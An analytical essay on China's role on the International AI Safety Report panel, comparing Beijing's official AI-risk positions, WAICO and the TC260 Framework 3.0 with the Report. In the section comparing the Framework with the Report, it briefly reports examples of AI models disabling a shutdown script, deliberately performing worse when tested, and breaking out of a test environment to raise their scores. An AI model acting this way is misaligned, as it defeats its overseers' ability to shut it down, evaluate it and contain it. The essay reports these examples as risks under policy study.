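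This would suit Beijing. Fudan University's article praises the preliminary report for placing the Global South at the centre of governance, recognising the contribution of Chinese open models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, and paying attention to AI's benefits. In 2024, Pouget and colleagues had predicted that a narrow focus on the risks of advanced AI could frustrate countries such as China and France that wanted to develop their own industries. The Fudan article does not mention the International AI Safety Report, although Bengio leads both efforts.

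China has a more direct role in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). President Xi Jinping presented it the next day as China's answer to the call of the Global South. UN Secretary-General António Guterres described it as a "natural development" of the governance initiative Xi launched in 2023 (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)).

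Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise were less impressed by WAICO. They noted that no Western countries and few African ones had signed, and described it as "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. WAICO is also aimed at cooperation between governments and does not, so far, carry out scientific reviews.

The closest Chinese parallel to the Report is the AI Safety and Governance Program of the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng leads the program with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the University of Cambridge. In March 2026 Zeng presented the outline of a report on how different parties understand the risks of frontier AI and how they could coordinate their responses. More than 50 experts discussed it, including people from the OECD and UNESCO. The conference plans to publish such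 a report every year. *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会成果丰硕* (Xia, 2026) reported that the first edition came out at the Wuzhen summit in November 2026.

Zeng helps set the agenda in that programme, whereas on Bengio's panel he comments on other people's drafts. Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax took part in the March discussion, but no Chinese company appears among the industry reviewers of the Report's 2026 edition. If Chinese developers start to treat the Wuzhen series as their main reference on frontier risks, the Report could lose part of the audience that China's seat was supposed to help it reach. One edition is too few to tell whether this will happen.

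China's well-established preference for the UN does not show that Beijing merely tolerates the Report, and none of these observers quotes a Chinese official on the subject. Singer and colleagues took CnAISDA as a sign that China was willing to discuss frontier AI outside the UN. The bodies also share people. Bengio leads both scientific reviews, and Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the 2024 paper with Pouget, which recommended this division of labour. The UN would produce a broad report with deep involvement from governments, and independent scientists would produce a faster one on advanced AI. A country that followed this advice would take part in both.

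Other governments also don't treat these groups as mutually exclusive. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement three weeks after joining Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI. But Tanner and colleagues report that some participants worried the two initiatives together would encourage people to see AI governance as a contest between two blocs. That perception would make a panel with a Chinese nominee and a British secretariat harder to sustain but more useful.

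### Opposition to any Chinese role

The panel's membership is based on the Bletchley summit's guest list, so those who opposed inviting China were in effect opposing its future seat. Liz Truss, a former British prime minister, wrote to Rishi Sunak in October 2023 asking him to withdraw the invitation. *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reports her argument that China had used technology to oppress millions of people, saw AI as a means of state control, and could not be expected to honour anything agreed at the summit. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, said the government's stance smelled of appeasement. He had earlier argued that China was not part of the "free world" and that engaging with it "only makes us look weak", according to HuffPost UK.

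Sunak replied that no serious strategy for AI could leave out one of the leading AI powers. His AI minister, Jonathan Berry, distinguished safety from technology, saying in City AM's *UK minister* that the summit would not discuss advances in AI, which Britain would want to share only with its allies. Another technology minister, Paul Scully, told Parliament (*China*, 2023) that the summit would deal with dangers such as the misuse of AI for biological or cyber attacks, and that Britain would engage with China where this served the national interest. Even Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who wanted a tougher policy on China, called the invitation "broadly good news". He accepted the risk that China would see what everyone else was doing and then go its own way.

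Most of these exchanges were about a two-day summit. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), published just before it, expected Britain to also invite China into a new global AI research body. It said the invitation would be a significant step because it would set the body apart from transatlantic and European initiatives, but it advised caution. Britain had excluded Huawei from its 5G network and had joined its allies in blaming Chinese state-backed actors for the 2021 cyberattacks on Microsoft Exchange.

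Truss's point about broken promises hardly applies to the panel, because the Report does not ask governments to promise anything. The danger of leaking technology is also small because, as Pouget and colleagues note, the interim report relied on published sources and had no way to use classified or company-confidential data. Duncan Smith's objection is harder to answer, since a seat gives Beijing some standing. The British government's assurances about limits on Chinese participation were not entirely reliable. Forrest and Devlin reported that Chinese officials would not be invited to the summit's second day, yet Wu Zhaohui attended its closed meetings.

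In the US, opposition extends to research collaboration. Singer and colleagues describe fears in Washington that technical cooperation could improve Chinese capabilities with military uses. They also describe proposed legislation to restrict joint AI research. In March 2025 the US put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a CnAISDA member, on its Entity List, which restricts the sale and transfer of American technology. AI Frontiers notes that the listing does not forbid non-commercial contact but is likely to discourage it.

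Bessent's criticism of the Sanders panel reflected a similar distrust. Sanders's reply about the two presidents answers the general objection to contact. The event was also a public discussion, so it is hard to see what technical secrets it could have revealed.

The panel is less open than that, which gives critics a better argument than the ones they made in 2023. Outsiders cannot see members' comments, so they cannot check whether any government's nominee has tried to soften a passage that might embarrass that government, for instance on surveillance. The Chair's final say limits the damage such an attempt could do. Publishing the comments after each edition would address the problem more directly than excluding China, and would apply equally to every other government on the panel.

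## What the evidence says about the points in dispute

Most of the evidence about China's seat is indirect. It consists of what Chinese officials said about AI in 2026, the objections that the Report records, and Chinese publications on the same risks.

### Whether Zeng speaks for Beijing

In his January 2026 interview with the People's Daily, Zeng put safety before speed. Beijing had a chance to take a similar position that September, when several American AI leaders called for slower development of the most capable models. One of them, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated approach. Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, that China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook".

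That rebuke does not show that Beijing would reject a slowdown whatever the terms. Amodei's essay presented the AI race as a contest between democratic and authoritarian regimes, which no Chinese spokesman could have endorsed. Lim (2026) argues in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing wants to take part as an equal when countries set AI standards.

But Chinese officials didn't argue for a slowdown at home either. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay that month on six categories of AI risk, in a journal affiliated with China's internet regulator. He began with political security, writing that hostile forces could use fake recordings and automated accounts to wage "public-opinion warfare" and that a convincing forgery of a senior leader could set off unrest. His remedies, in Lee's summary, were stronger Party leadership, tighter governance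 of data and online information, better monitoring of risks and more domestic technology. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) also reports both the warnings and the refusal. Chen starts from the fear that AI will weaken the Party's control of the country, while Zeng mainly fears that people will lose control of AI.

On 14 September, the day of the foreign ministry's rebuke, China also released a document much closer to Zeng's concerns, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, prepared it under the internet regulator's guidance. The preface describes early signs that AI can improve itself recursively, and calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of progress will move beyond human control. Yet the Framework's principles give development and safety equal weight and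 make innovation the "first priority". In January, Zeng put safety first. His Wuzhen interview in November, in which he denied any trade-off between development and safety, is easier to reconcile with the official view.

Later in September, Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese side did not use it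 in public. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) refers only to AI, as does the State Council's text, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes next to the almost identical American one. The talks may well cover systems that far exceed human ability, but their name is not evidence that Beijing has adopted Zeng's concern about such systems.

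Xiao (2026) notes in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* that Trump and Xi had already agreed to the dialogue in Beijing in May, two years after the last official talks on AI between their countries, so it was not a response to the calls for a slowdown either. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes plans to share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz notes that nobody has specified which incidents would count. Neither government agreed to slow anything down. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, though this is only his account.

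Official warnings became stronger in November. On the 19th, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Zeng had asked the Security Council for effective human control of weapons three years earlier, but many others had too.

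Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, had warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post (jacquesthibs, 2026), reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The journal did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

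Beijing therefore accepts much of what Zeng says about the risks, but not the slower pace he recommended in January. The evidence for this is fairly strong, because the foreign ministry, the security minister, the standards committee and the Party's journal have all taken similar positions. The State Council also wants the adoption of AI agents and new smart devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, which leaves little room for going slowly. It is much less clear whether Zeng's warnings influenced the official ones. Lee finds that China's researchers on frontier risks have far less institutional authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* likewise suggests that academic debates have had little influence on policy.

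Many people in China do not share Zeng's sense of urgency. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of human-level AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority, because it thought this unlikely in the near term. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes a common belief that the state could simply shut down a rogue system and arrest those responsible. Zeng's views on superintelligence are therefore a poor guide to what the government that nominated him will do.

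### Whether the seat changed the Report

The most direct evidence is a page headed "Differing views" in the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024). It has only two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish member.

Seoighe objected that the report's tone was "excessively negative". He thought readers might conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which would weaken the report's effect on policymakers. He asked for future editions to cover AI's effects on education, democratic processes and the supply of information, along with regulation that could reduce the harm. He also called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

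Zeng was on the panel but has no entry on that page. No Chinese objection to the full 2025 and 2026 editions is known either, although the evidence for those is less direct.

Zeng may have left no objection because he agreed with the draft, because he took little interest in it, or because he objected in private and the writers changed the text. His silence is likely in all three cases, so it does not favour any one of them. Thirty-one of the 32 members left no note, yet the interim report says its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", so there was more disagreement than the page records.

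The page is also a poor way to detect influence, because it shows only the objections that the writers did not resolve. Seoighe's complaint about the tone appears there because he commented on the draft and was not satisfied with the result. The most effective member of the panel might never appear there if the writers resolved all of that member's objections.

In his foreword, Bengio thanks the panel's members for first shaping the report's scope and then commenting on the full draft, and says they "broadened and strengthened" it. This is testimony from the person who decided on the text, though a chair would be expected to be gracious. He credits the panel as a group and does not attribute any change to a particular country. He also planned to say more in the next edition about the global "AI divide", the unequal access to AI's benefits. That would suit China, which had asked at Bletchley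 for more representation of developing countries, but the members from Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had at least as much reason to ask for it.

There is no evidence that China's seat on the panel changed the Report, and very little that it had no effect. The 2026 edition highlights an earlier version of TC260's Framework and the safety commitments of 17 Chinese companies, according to *Experts examine AI's potential risks*, a China Daily article (Xu, 2026). Zeng could have suggested either, but so could Kwan Yee Ng or the two senior advisers from Tsinghua, and a competent writer might have included both without prompting.

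### Whether the Report reached China

At least some Chinese journalists and academics noticed the Report. Xu covered a seminar on it in Washington in February 2026 and respectfully described it as a comprehensive global assessment, with China among the countries that nominated or supported its experts. The article mentions the growing strength of Chinese models, but also reports the warning that developers cannot recall open-weight models once released. That warning applies to many of China's best-known models, so the coverage was not merely flattering. The article does not mention Zeng, though China Daily had printed excerpts from his interview two days earlier. It was written in English from Washington, so it shows little about what officials in Beijing read.

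*Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026) summarises an analysis that Fudan University's AI governance centre published on WeChat. The two research assistants ask what trends the Report reveals and whether the world has become safer since the previous edition. Their summary mentions neither Zeng nor China's seat. It shows that specialists were reading the Report within weeks, but not that the Report influenced policy.

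Framework 3.0 is a better test, because regulators may use it. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that it is not mandatory but "serves as a benchmark". TC260 sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those from its use, and those from its wider effects on society. The Report's three categories, which date from the interim version, look similar, but the two schemes sort particular risks differently.

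| Risk | Framework 3.0 | The Report's interim version |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Split between two categories: models that behave unexpectedly have an inherent flaw, while AI's escape from human control is a derived risk | A malfunction; researchers disagree about how likely it is |
| Cyberattacks | A risk of use, including attacks that an AI agent starts on its own while pursuing a legitimate task | A malicious use |
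| Biological risks | Recognised, according to Lee | A malicious use, under "dual use science" |

TC260 and the Report overlap most on loss of control. TC260 describes models disabling a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately performing worse when they detected a test, and breaking out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. The Report raises concerns about the same kinds of behaviour, but TC260 attributes its examples only to "industry reports". The last example closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, five months after the Report's latest edition. TC260 must have learned of that kind of incident from another source, and could have found the other examples that way too.

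The Framework's proposed response also has a domestic precedent. It calls for laws together with systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and all of these except the laws appeared in the formula from the Politburo's April 2025 study session. The Carnegie Endowment traces the first hint of frontier safety concerns in official Chinese policy back further, to a set of ethical norms from September 2021, more than two years before the Bletchley summit.

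The Framework shows how much the discussion of cyberattacks had changed by the autumn of 2026. TC260 considers criminals who can now launch complex attacks with instructions in ordinary language, defences that cannot keep up, and agents that form an intention to attack without being asked. Some of the Framework's other entries reflect Beijing's own interests, such as the risk that certain countries will use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. The interim report has no section on this.

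Biological risks are the weakest basis for a comparison. According to AI Safety in China, China's arms control white paper flagged the combination of AI with dual-use chemicals but did not address other ways AI could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The Framework's recognition of biological risks is therefore a step towards the Report's position, but such risks are so common in Western safety documents that TC260 could have taken them from many sources.

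The preface says the Framework builds on its two predecessors and does not mention the Report. It credits specialist bodies, research institutes and companies without naming any, so it does not show whether Zeng took part. If he did, he could have contributed as a researcher or through his other Chinese posts, without drawing on his work for Bengio. TC260 singles out WAICO as a platform for international cooperation.

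The best-documented borrowing went from the Chinese Framework to the Report. Framework 2.0 came out in September 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment called it a comprehensive statement of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understood AI's risks. The Report discussed it five months later, and TC260 then built version 3.0 on version 2.0. Some of the resemblance between the newest Framework and the latest Report may therefore come from Framework 2.0's influence on the Report.

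The specialists whose discussion Tanner and colleagues summarised also claimed that the Report's three categories appear in Chinese AI law. The Framework does not confirm this, because it is not a law and divides the risks differently. Its category of derived risks first appeared in the 2025 version, after the Report's first full edition, so some borrowing from the Report is possible. But flaws, misuse and wider social effects are an obvious way to divide the risks of almost any technology.
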